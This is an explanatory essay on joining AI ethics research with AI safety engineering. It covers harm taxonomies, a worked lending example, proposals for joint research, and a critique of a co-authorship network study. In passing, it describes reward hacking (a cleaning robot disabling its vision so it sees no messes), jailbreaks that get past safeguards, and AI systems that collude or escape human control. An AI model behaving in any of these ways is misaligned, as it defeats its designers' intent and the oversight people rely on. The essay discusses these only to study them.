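# Whether ethicists and safety engineers can join the study of AI harms to their mitigation

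## Who ethicists and safety engineers are, and what a feedback loop requires

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research on the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. AI ethics covers their social and moral effects, such as unfair treatment, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. AI safety covers how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or the pursuit of goals their designers did not intend. System safety engineering is an older discipline that comes from aviation and other hazardous industries. It treats safety as a property of a whole system of machines, people and organisations.

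Roughly speaking, ethics researchers describe whom AI systems harm and how, while engineers build the safeguards. Joining the two would mean using descriptions of harm to design safeguards, then using the safeguards' measured results to correct the descriptions. Researchers disagree about whether the fields should attempt this. Judging whether anyone has succeeded requires knowing who the groups are, what they mean by harm, and what would count as a complete feedback loop.

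### Three groups of researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and models. Others ask which people or institutions are accountable for a harm, or try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. The field's main conferences are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

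FAccT accepted 325 of a record 985 submissions, according to its programme chairs (2026). Of the accepted papers, 115 focused primarily on evaluation and only 32 on developing and deploying systems. These counts are a crude guide, since a paper on evaluation may also contain a repair, but they suggest that the field examines systems more often than it builds them. Most of its members are not moral philosophers, and 30 of the papers focused primarily on normative questions. FAccT invites statisticians, lawyers and sociologists as well as philosophers. It lists sociotechnical approaches to AI safety among its topics and excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns".

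AI safety began with concerns that a FAccT reviewer might well have put in that category. Roytburg and Miller trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the possibility that a machine far more intelligent than people could bring about human extinction. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, proposed a more practical programme. Their subject was accidents, by which they meant "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges from poor design, and they described five research problems with the help of a fictional office-cleaning robot:

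- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for an office free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: it cannot ask people about every object it picks up, yet it must learn to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with mopping strategies, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
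- Robustness to distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and that concerns needed grounding in real machine learning research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy and fairness, but they treated accidents as a separate class of problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of that paper's five problems with real cases to look for what the original definitions had missed.

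System safety engineers start from a different idea of what goes wrong. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, defines it as "the management of hazards". *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2016) extends it well beyond machinery, to cases such as a drug recall and the contamination of a Canadian town's water supply. The discipline's central claim is that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from the way parts interact. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were meant to detect the ground, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected that noise, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software registered the noise as a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface, even though no single component had broken.

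"Safety engineer" can therefore mean either an AI safety researcher or a system safety engineer. If a bank asks for a safer lending model, the AI safety researcher is likely to examine what the model optimises and how it behaves on unfamiliar data. The system safety engineer will also want to know what the loan officer does with a refusal and whether anyone reads the appeals. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticises the dominant approach to AI safety for mistaking safety for the reliability of a model. Still, the two fields overlap. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, note that much technical work in AI safety, such as testing how models cope with unfamiliar inputs, fits the methods of safety engineering, but theoretical arguments about the goals of future systems do not.

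### From a component to a harm

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows from system safety a chain of terms that links part of an AI system to the harm it does to a person: component, attribute, measure, criterion, hazard, harm. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply in one month to a lender whose model approves or refuses loans.

The component is the model's output, the list of approvals and refusals. An attribute is an observable property of a component or of the system, here how approvals are divided between men and women. A measure quantifies the attribute. If the lender approves 600 men and 420 women, the measure called disparate impact divides the women's approval rate by the men's, giving 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. The criterion is the threshold at which the value becomes unacceptable. One common rule of thumb sets it at 0.80, so this lender fails.

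The failure signals a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In this case, the hazard is that women systematically receive fewer loans. A harm is an adverse effect that somebody experiences, such as a woman's delivery business closing because she could not borrow the money to repair her van.

A hazard can occur without causing harm. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state that leads to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions, and those conditions may not arise. A chemical plant can release toxic material on a day when the wind carries it away from the town. Similarly, a woman who gets equal terms from another bank the next morning has lost little. Harm can also occur when the score shows no hazard, which is a bigger problem for anyone relying on the score. A lender could score 0.85 and pass while women who expect a refusal never apply and so are left out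 of the calculation.

Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to state hazards for the whole system and never for a component. By that rule, the hazard would be that the lender refuses women who would have repaid, and a low ratio in the model's output would be only a possible cause. Analysts would look for causes in the branch staff and the application form as well as in the model.

### Five kinds of harm

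In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) give the best-developed list of harms that can occur at the end of the chain. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five types. Sociotechnical harms arise from technology and social conditions together.

| Type of harm | What goes wrong | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces beliefs that place some social groups below others | Advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for first names associated with Black people |
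| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities, resources or information from marginalised groups | Advertisers target housing by race, which leaves minority buyers and renters with fewer options |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Speech recognition got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's privacy, well-being or control over their life | After a woman left a controlling partner, her car's air conditioning cut out as she drove, and she learned that a second person was connected through the car's app |
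| Social system | A system damages society at large, including politics, culture, the economy and the environment | Automated accounts create a false appearance of mass agreement and sway votes |

One event can belong to several types. The lender's refusals are allocative, and also representational if the model has learned a stereotype about women and money.

Shelby and colleagues searched mainly academic literature for their list, and they say their sources leave out the work of community advocates, which matters for everything built on the list. They also warn that a fixed list can draw attention away from harms outside it.

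Comparing Shelby and colleagues' categories with the five problems of Amodei and colleagues also shows why the fields find it hard to exchange results. Shelby and colleagues sort harms by what happens to people and societies, while Amodei and colleagues sort problems by where in the design process something went wrong. A woman may be denied a loan because of a badly chosen objective, unrepresentative training data, or a branch manager's misuse of a sound model, and an engineer can't tell which from the term "allocative harm". Nor can anyone tell from the term "reward hacking" who gets hurt, so somebody has to connect the two classifications case by case.

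### The loop, step by step

Engineers define feedback precisely. In the model that Leveson and Thomas use, a controller acts on a system, receives information about the effect and adjusts what it does next, as air traffic controllers do when they keep aircraft apart. Rismani and colleagues apply this to AI and treat measures as the feedback signals. A data team can use a measure of dataset quality to rebalance its data, and designers can learn things from users' reports that the model's scores did not show.

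For the invented lender, a full circuit has six steps.

1. Characterise the harm. Researchers interview women whom the lender has refused. Many have always repaid their debts but spent some years out of work caring for relatives, and the model counts the gap as a risk.
2. Turn the account into a requirement. Leveson and Thomas do this by inverting the hazard: "aircraft come too close" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance". Here, the lender must not refuse a reliable borrower because of a gap spent on care. The requirement leaves open how to achieve this, so that engineers do not settle on one solution too early.
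3. Measure. Among applicants with clean repayment records, the lender refuses 45% of those with a care gap and 20% of those without.
4. Mitigate. Engineers retrain the model without the employment-gap variable.
5. Measure again, in the same way and on comparable applicants. The refusal rates are now 24% and 20%.
6. Revise the characterisation. The researchers return to the women and find that those who now get loans pay more interest, because a separate pricing model still uses the gap. The harm has moved from refusal to cost, and the next requirement has to address pricing.

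The approval ratio of 0.70 would not have led anyone to the employment gap. The researchers needed interviews to find the cause, and more interviews to discover that the repair had shifted the harm elsewhere. They also needed access to the lender's models to repair anything.

The loop is likely to be weak at two handovers. Between the first and second steps, a description has to become something an engineer can build, and between the fifth and sixth, a number has to reach people who can interpret it. Shelby and colleagues found a similar division in the literature they reviewed. Machine learning researchers often cite harm as a reason for technical work but less often study it directly, while social scientists often focus on harm but may cover only one type.

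### Four tests of a closed loop

Plenty of projects can claim some of these steps. Four tests, applied together, separate a closed loop from a partial one.

The test of origin is where the account of harm came from. A project passes if the account came from people who study the harm or suffer it, and fails if engineers picked a fairness measure because their software already included it. Following established safety practice does not guarantee a pass, because Leveson and Thomas allow management, government regulations or customers to define the losses that an analysis should prevent, and a woman whom the lender turned away may not be among them.

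Engineers have taken up the account only if it changed an engineering decision, such as what data went into the model, how the product behaves, when it launched, or who reviews its refusals. Citing the account in a design document does not count, and neither does holding a workshop after which the team ships what it had already planned.

To pass the check, someone must have measured the effect of the change with something tied to the original harm. This standard is demanding. Rismani and colleagues surveyed 791 measures and found no component-level measurement that anyone had traced to a harm users experienced. For the lender, a better approval ratio would be weak evidence, since it could rise because different people applied that month. Comparing reliable borrowers with and without a care gap would come much closer to measuring the original harm, and following up with the women themselves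 would come closer still.

Return requires that the result changed either the account of the harm or the next mitigation. A good result can meet this requirement as well as a bad one, for example if a successful trial leads the lender to extend the repair to its mortgage business. A result that nobody acts on does not meet it, even if the repair worked.

The four tests don't measure whether the harm went down. A loop can close even if the mitigation fails, provided somebody measures the failure and uses the result, and a one-off repair can do a great deal of good without closing the loop.

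In a hypothetical example, a city uses speech recognition to transcribe emergency calls. Sociologists interview residents with a strong regional accent, who describe having to repeat their address while a relative lies injured, and this settles origin. The supplier's engineers add recordings of the accent to the training data, which is uptake. They then compare calls from before and after the change and find that these callers repeat an address in 12% of calls, down from 30%, so the project passes the check. The same data show no improvement for older callers. The engineers put the figures in a closing report and move to other work, and the sociologists never see the figures. A year later, the supplier sells the system to a second city with the original description of the problem, which mentions accent but not age.

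## Arguments for and against joint research

The first proposals for joint research grew out of a dispute between researchers who wanted the public to worry about biased algorithms and others who wanted it to worry about machines that might one day end civilisation. People who tried to reconcile the two groups mostly wanted them to stop competing for attention, and said little about how an interview with someone refused a loan might change a lending model. Later proposals, and the objections to them, address that question more directly.

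### Proposals from 2018 to 2023

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists want to focus on AI that exists or soon will, and futurists on AI that could transform the world. Baum traces part of the futurist view to the principle that all lives count equally, including future lives, which may be far more numerous. The same principle leads other people to oppose racial bias in criminal sentencing, a problem that a strict futurist may consider minor.

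Baum proposed dividing AI researchers instead into "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Societalists focused on present-day AI and those focused on long-term AI could together make concern for social effects normal among AI researchers, do technical research that applies to both present and future systems, and help governments acquire expertise in AI. As an example of such research, Baum cited the accident problems described by Amodei and colleagues, which both sides praised. Baum also advised starting with present-day issues, because it is easier to persuade people to care about them, in the hope that researchers would still care about social effects when long-term AI became near-term. The plan is vague in places. For example, Baum mentions with approval a policy of telling developers to choose the design that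 is "more beneficial to society", which is not specific enough to guide the design of a lending model.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that people concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with its distant risks need each other's work. The latter have reason to follow present-day work because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could shape long-term outcomes. People who work on present harms could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

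Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made a more specific request in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that aligning an advanced system with human values depends on facts about human rationality, emotion and bias that only experiments on people can supply. Their proposal would bring social scientists into the engineering, but studying how people make judgements differs from finding out whom a system has hurt.

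Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted that "near-term" and "long-term" described the disagreement. They argued that the labels mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. A researcher can give any combination of answers. For example, a study of how today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations concerns both present technology and the distant future, and Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that both camps may neglect such topics. The labels also lead people to talk past each other. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon.

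In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) expect some disagreements to last, so they propose using incompletely theorised agreements, an idea from constitutional law. In these, people agree on a practical measure without agreeing on why it is right. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute looks intractable, and Stix and Maas say they helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. For AI, the two authors suggest norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military systems, and policies against disinformation and the covert manipulation of citizens.

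Stix and Maas's evidence that unity helps is historical and rather weak. Nanotechnology researchers may have lost political influence in the early 2000s because of a public quarrel. Biologists agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA at Asilomar in 1975, and a group of scientists with common, concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. All three cases concern influence on policy, and three chosen cases can't show how often unity works. Stix and Maas acknowledge that the kind of agreement they propose may break when circumstances change, or cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. Worst of all, it may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development" that commits nobody to anything.

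Using the results of mitigation to guide further research poses a further difficulty, because the two groups may support the same measure for different reasons. For example, both might support delaying the public release of a powerful model, one to limit fraud against pensioners and the other to set a precedent for more dangerous systems. If the fraud continues anyway, the first group has a reason to drop the measure and the second does not. The groups can agree on the measure without discussing their reasons, but they need to discuss them to interpret its result.

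Other researchers have tried to make the connection within the research itself, as Raji and Dobbe did in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, Lazar and Nelson (2023) would broaden AI safety to include social science. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also quote Weidinger and colleagues (2023), who drew inspiration from system safety engineering for a sociotechnical approach to generative AI. Weidinger and colleagues argued that generative AI was already breaking down the barrier between the ethics and safety communities, and that one approach could cover the risks that concern each.

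### What counts as AI safety

Defining the common field by engineering methods would exclude some research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore reject what they call the Engineering Conception of AI safety, which they see in the work of Weidinger and colleagues. They also reject the Catastrophic Conception, which confines the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. They prefer the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. This definition would include research on both biased lending and machines that escape human control.

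Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best argument for joint research is that harms of very different sizes can have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained. They conclude that research on both kinds of harm should appear at the same conferences, and that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. They respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would then lose priority by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, although they suspect that it doesn't.

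Another argument for the broad definition is that it would lead to less harm, but this argument is less convincing. It is based on an imagined community that ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Such a community would do well, but a broad label does not make anyone rank projects that way. For example, a conference could adopt the Safety Conception and go on accepting the same papers.

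### Shared tests, venues and methods

Roytburg and Miller believe that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, and they make three practical recommendations.

Supporters of joint research want shared benchmarks, because safety researchers mostly test models by attacking them while ethics researchers audit them for bias, and the two standards barely overlap. One benchmark could require a model both to treat groups fairly and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its safeguards. For example, a filter might stop 96 of 100 jailbreaks but block harmless questions in one dialect three times as often as in another. It would score very well on a jailbreak test, but the combined benchmark would expose the unequal blocking. That benchmark would still measure only the model's outputs, however, and speakers of the dialect might care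 more about some other failure.

They also want conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together, with mixed panels to review the results. They praise the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) as a start, but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Requiring co-authorship would no doubt produce more joint papers, but it is harder to say whether it would change any AI system.

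Their third recommendation is to combine methods. Interpretability research, which studies how a model computes its output, could help auditors find the source of a bias. Participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help design it, could help engineers decide which human values the system should follow. This looks like the most useful of the three recommendations for a feedback loop, since each field would give the other methods it could use.

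### Four ways of handling the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, are more cautious about unity. They distinguish four ways researchers can respond to the tension between the fields and see some use in each.

| Mode | What researchers do | What they may gain | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | They expose whose evidence counts and who decides what is "real" safety or "serious" ethics | Personal attacks and caricature |
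| Disengagement | Avoid the other field's concerns | They keep their focus on technical work and protect their funding from political fights | Stereotypes harden because nobody examines them |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share venues but split the work, with fairness for one side and alignment for the other | They build broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators | Problems that belong to both fields get lost, and each field reinvents the other's ideas |
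| Critical bridging | Map their disagreements and collaborate where they can | They define problems, tests and standards together | Compromise weakens governance where the two sides' goals conflict |

Nearly all the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified fall under disengagement. They want more critical bridging, which could mean workshops built around a disagreement or evaluations that both fields design, but they defend it only for research problems that the fields share. They think that linking the communities themselves, or reconciling their moral and political outlooks, may be neither feasible nor desirable, because the groups have different priorities and funders, and a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of inquiry. They leave "sociotechnical AI safety" out of their analysis because they find it unclear what the term means in practice and how such work differs from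 other safety research.

### Five problems to work on together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then looked for places where papers that do engage with the other field leave room for joint work. They found five.

The largest overlap between the two fields concerns what an evaluation can prove. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe, a tool for reading information from inside a model, may detect whether a sentence contains a negation instead of whether the model represents the sentence as true, as its designers intended. Both groups doubt construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to produce a joint account of what evaluations can establish.

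They also want systematic studies of how safeguards interfere with one another. Methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. Researchers have also proved that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than training it to be only one of these. Someone should find out who is harmed when safeguards conflict. Of the five problems, this one fits a feedback loop best, because a measured side effect gives researchers a reason to revise their description of the harm.

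Safety researchers tend to ask who might misuse open models, which anyone can download and run, while some ethics researchers ask who controls AI and who can afford it if companies keep their models closed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find plenty of debate about how much central control is justified, but few technical answers that take both concerns into account.

Another problem arises when many AI systems operate together. Systems that are individually safe may collude, or may all fail at once because they share a component. Safety and ethics researchers have both noticed this, but only six of the papers that engage with the other field discuss it.

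The final topic is public oversight of companies that race to develop AI. Researchers in both fields largely agree that competition undermines precautions, but disagree about whether anyone could enforce cooperation between developers and states. Among papers that try to bridge the fields, safety papers often discuss auditing and incident reporting, while ethics papers rarely do, although accountability is one of their field's main concerns.

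These five are best treated as leads to investigate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort the contents of 163 papers into themes and did not check the results against an independent human reading. They also left out cases where the two fields' goals may be incompatible, so their list could make collaboration look easier than it is.

Together, the proposals form an argument for a closed loop between the study of harms and their mitigation. A mitigation needs an account of the harm it is supposed to reduce. That account may be wrong, so somebody has to test it. Neither ethicists nor engineers can do both jobs alone, so they should work together. Critics object to every step of this argument.

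### Mitigations need an account of harm

An engineer can hardly reduce a harm without some idea of what it is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that safety research usually asks how to prevent a given outcome. It therefore assumes that the outcome is harmful and detectable. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 2,182 AI safety papers, found that their abstracts describe what a model does, such as producing a dangerous output, but seldom who suffers from it. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI ethics centres on the experience of affected communities, though with varying rigour and success. Ethics researchers therefore seem better placed to describe who is harmed.

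Some ethicists do not want joint research because they think AI safety draws attention away from the people they study. Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that "hand-wringing" about superhuman machines was a distraction from discrimination that people were already building into algorithms. Roytburg and Miller describe the general argument that talent, money and attention are finite, so spending them on unlikely catastrophes makes marginalised groups wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

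One reply is that present and future risks are connected. Stix and Maas argue that AI's present effects, for example on jobs and surveillance, change how vulnerable a society will be to later dangers. This gives futurists a reason to care about present harms, but it does not really resolve the complaint about resources, because a funder could accept the argument and still put nearly all the money into future risks.

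*Whose Safety?* tests the critics' claim more directly. Of the 2,182 safety papers it covers, only 28, or 1.3%, address catastrophic risk, though this count doesn't measure funding or political attention. None of the papers names Black communities. Researchers mostly classify documented harms to those communities as bias and publish work on them as ethics. The critics seem right that safety research overlooks people whom AI already harms, but wrong to blame an obsession with catastrophe. A joint project that started from the people affected would help to correct the omission.

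Engineers have their own objection, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. They say that ethical critique often concerns whole institutions, and that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" does not tell anyone what to change in a model's design or training. This is true of some ethics research, but it is a weak argument against collaboration, because a joint team would work on turning broad complaints into requirements. The invented lender's engineers could not use "be fair to women", but they could build and test the requirement about care gaps that came out of the interviews. Some critique will stay general because its target is general. An ethicist who recommends a stronger regulator is addressing a legislature, so a machine learning team's inability to carry out the advice is not a flaw in it.

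### Accounts of harm need testing

A description of harm usually includes claims about causes, and these can be mistaken. For example, filtering a language model's toxic text can disadvantage the minority that the filter is meant to protect, even though it seems an obvious remedy. Researchers who only described the harm would not have learned this.

A more radical objection is that testing a remedy requires a system to test it on. Research that links the study of harms to their mitigation therefore starts with a product and asks how to make it less harmful, which leaves no obvious place for the answer "nobody should build this". Suppose a landlord installs face recognition at the entrance to a block of flats, and it locks out dark-skinned tenants more often than others. After tenants complain, engineers retrain the system until the error rates match. The repair succeeds by the agreed measure,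 but tenants who objected to the cameras as such are now worse off, because the landlord can track all the tenants accurately. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede part of this point when they say that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and even their broad definition of AI safety excludes much of the work on those questions.

Defenders of the loop can reply that withdrawing a product is also a mitigation. Companies have withdrawn facial analysis products, and none of the four tests requires keeping a product. Much depends on who has the authority to stop the product, because a joint team that reports to the manager in charge of shipping it will probably look for repairs. The objection therefore seems right about many likely projects, but not about loops in general. A team could partly address it by deciding, before it measures anything,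 what result would end the project.

Testing also can't settle what people ought to value. If 800 of the lender's 1,000 male applicants and 600 of its 1,000 female applicants would instead repay a loan, a model that identifies them all perfectly approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women. The ratio is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, which is below the 0.80 threshold. The lender could reach the threshold by also approving 40 women who will default (0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80) or by refusing 50 men who would repay (0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80). Or it could keep the model and reject the threshold. The lender can use better data to estimate how many people each choice would hurt, but not to determine which choice is fair.

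Some of the disagreement between the fields is of this kind. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention the questions of whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people, and whether the worst off should come first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers that confront the other field sometimes question whether anyone can combine plural, contested values into a single target for a model.

Stix and Maas propose that people agree on measures and set aside their reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a shared vocabulary that separates disputes about facts from conflicts about values, so that collaboration does not create a false consensus. Neither idea resolves the conflict, but a loop between studying harms and mitigating them can at least reduce the factual part. Two people who disagree about the lender's options may disagree less once they know how a default affects a borrower's later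 life.

### Neither group can do both jobs alone

The premise that neither group can do the other's work is false if taken literally. Fairness researchers both describe biases and develop ways to correct them, and a computer scientist can learn to interview people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise the possibility of joint doctoral programmes that would train more researchers in both fields. The premise is more plausible as a description of the usual situation, since an ethicist outside a company can seldom retrain its model, and an engineer inside it may never meet the people the model refuses.

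One argument against joint research is that an ethicist who depends on a company for data, and perhaps for a salary, has an incentive to describe harms that the company can fix cheaply. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that people may use the other field's concerns as cover without changing their own priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry similarly about developers who equate safety with preventing future catastrophes and resist effective regulation in the meantime. A critic who joins a company also can't count on staying there, since several companies have dissolved their ethics teams.

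Ethicists can take part in joint research without becoming employees of an AI company. They can describe the harm and check the repair, while the company's engineers do the work in between. This protects the ethicists' independence only if they control what they publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a paper that recommends audit reporting standards independent of the audited firms, but they leave open how to pay for collaboration without favouring one side. Outsiders also have less access than employees, so they may see only a system's outputs and never learn why a repair failed.

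If outsiders describe harms and insiders build mitigations, they are already close to a division of labour, and perhaps that would be enough. Ethicists could publish their accounts of harm and engineers could read them without a joint conference. Stix and Maas do not want the communities to merge fully, because they think variety is generally good for a science. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want much closer integration and would abolish separate ethics and safety teams.

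The four tests suggest that a division of labour would work better for passing accounts of harm to engineers than for passing results back to the researchers who study harm. An engineer can act on a published account without meeting its author, so reading it may be enough. But in the hypothetical emergency-call project, the sociologists never saw the finding about older callers because passing it on was nobody's job. A clause in the supplier's contract that required it to send its figures to the sociologists, and paid them for a second round of interviews, would probably have fixed this with less effort than merging two research fields.

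## What publication records show about collaboration

Most arguments about joint research assume that AI ethics and AI safety researchers now work largely apart. Three studies have tried to measure this separation by counting co-authorships, papers that discuss the other field, and papers that mention harm to people. All three found a wide gap, but part of it comes from how the researchers sorted the papers.

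### Sorting papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that were not about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

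The keywords also determined the labels. A paper that matched only safety keywords was labelled pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords was pure ethics, and one that matched both was mixed. Roytburg and Miller pooled each author's papers and labelled the author the same way, so somebody with twelve ethics matches and one safety match counts as mixed. They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together. They left out authors with only one paper in the collection, which reduced the network to 4,564 people.

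Their main result is that 83.1% of the links join authors in the same category. They call this percentage homophily, after the tendency of similar people to associate with each other. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the term for collaborating with people of the same gender or race more often than chance would predict. The difference matters because a raw percentage can be high even if nobody prefers collaborators like themselves. In a field with 95 engineers and five lawyers, about 90% of links would join two engineers if people chose collaborators at random.

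### A network of six authors

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo work on safety, and Dev, Eve and Finn work on ethics. Each has written a paper with the other two in their field, and Cleo has also written one with Dev. Six of the seven co-author links are within a field, so homophily is 6/7, or 86%.

Researchers judge whether 86% is high by comparing it with a null model, a version of the network in which the fields make no difference. One null model keeps the links and shuffles the labels. There are 20 ways to give three of the six people a safety label. Across these arrangements, an average of 2.8 of the seven links, or 40%, join people with the same label. Only two arrangements reach 86%, the real one and the one in which the trios swap labels. Chance alone would produce a result this high one time in ten, which is too often to rule out chance as the explanation.

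The other null model keeps the labels and each person's number of co-authors but rewires the links. For example, replacing Ana–Ben and Dev–Eve with Ana–Dev and Ben–Eve lowers homophily to 4/7, or 57%. Many random rewirings show how much of a result comes from some people having more co-authors than others.

Roytburg and Miller ran each model 1,000 times. Far fewer than one in 100 of the random networks matched the homophily of the real one.

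### What the 83.1% measures

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but by their own labels, 51.0% of the 4,564 authors are mixed, 27.0% are pure safety and 22.0% are pure ethics. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot share a link, because any paper they wrote together would make at least one of them mixed. The links the study reports between the fields could therefore not exist if every author were exclusively focused on one field.

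According to the study, 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their field. For every 100 links between safety researchers, this implies about 36 links between the fields and 77 between ethics researchers. Of these 213 links, 177 stay within a field, or 83.1%. Since these two groups alone account for the 83.1% figure, the calculation seems to have assigned mixed authors to one field or the other. The figure is better read as the share of links between people who lean toward the same field.

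That is still high, since only about half the links would stay within a group by chance with two groups of roughly these sizes. But the method produces some of the excess, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. When five people write a paper about jailbreaks, it links them all to one another and also pushes all five towards the safety label. Shuffling the labels removes that connection, so a network could have more within-group links than the null model even if its authors had chosen their collaborators without regard to field.

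A second network in the study largely avoids this problem because its points are papers, each labeled from its own text. Two papers are linked if they share an author. Homophily falls to 71.2% in this network. Only 46.5% of the links from safety papers lead to other safety papers, and the rest lead to ethics papers.

Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure to a small number of "bridge" authors. The figure could also mean that many researchers write about both subjects, as the large share of mixed authors suggests. That share is not conclusive, since one stray keyword is enough for an author to count as mixed, and only 9.5% of the papers are mixed.

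The safety label is also broad. *Whose Safety?* reclassified 4,317 of the same papers using a narrower definition. Its labels matched 81.1% of the original ethics labels but only 27.3% of the original safety labels. Most of the papers that lost the safety label were about the reliability of ordinary models or about machine learning in general. The network may therefore partly measure the distance between ethicists and engineers who would not call themselves safety researchers.

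### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller also measured the number of steps between authors, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. They found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest, and most pairs would be more than five steps apart even if the fields made no difference.

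The study's most striking claim is that contact between the fields depends on very few researchers. Of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, 58.0% pass through the top 1% of authors, ranked by number of co-authors. The null models estimate how much of this concentration would occur by chance.

| Network | Paths through top 1% of authors | Paths through top 5% | Paths through top 5% after removing 200 leading authors |
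|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 58.0% | 88.1% | 50.8% |
| Labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% | 47.5% |
| Links rewired | 38.3% | 77.0% | 18.3% |

With random labels, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network. Well-connected people lie on many paths however the network is divided. In the six-author example, all nine paths between a safety researcher and an ethicist involve Cleo and Dev. If the safety labels go to Ana, Dev and Eve instead, seven of the nine cross-field paths still start at, end at or pass through Cleo or Dev. The comparison with rewired links shows that the real network is unusually concentrated, but it doesn't show that the boundary between safety and ethics is the cause.

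The evidence for fragility is even weaker. Roytburg and Miller write that removing leading authors causes a drop that "far outpaces the decay in our null models", but by their own figures the drop is smaller than in either null model. Removing 200 authors lowers the top 5%'s share of paths by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. The measure is also a poor test of fragility, because it gives the share of paths that run through leading authors, not the number of people who lose contact when those authors leave. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller also attribute more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, although the figures in the table are for authors.

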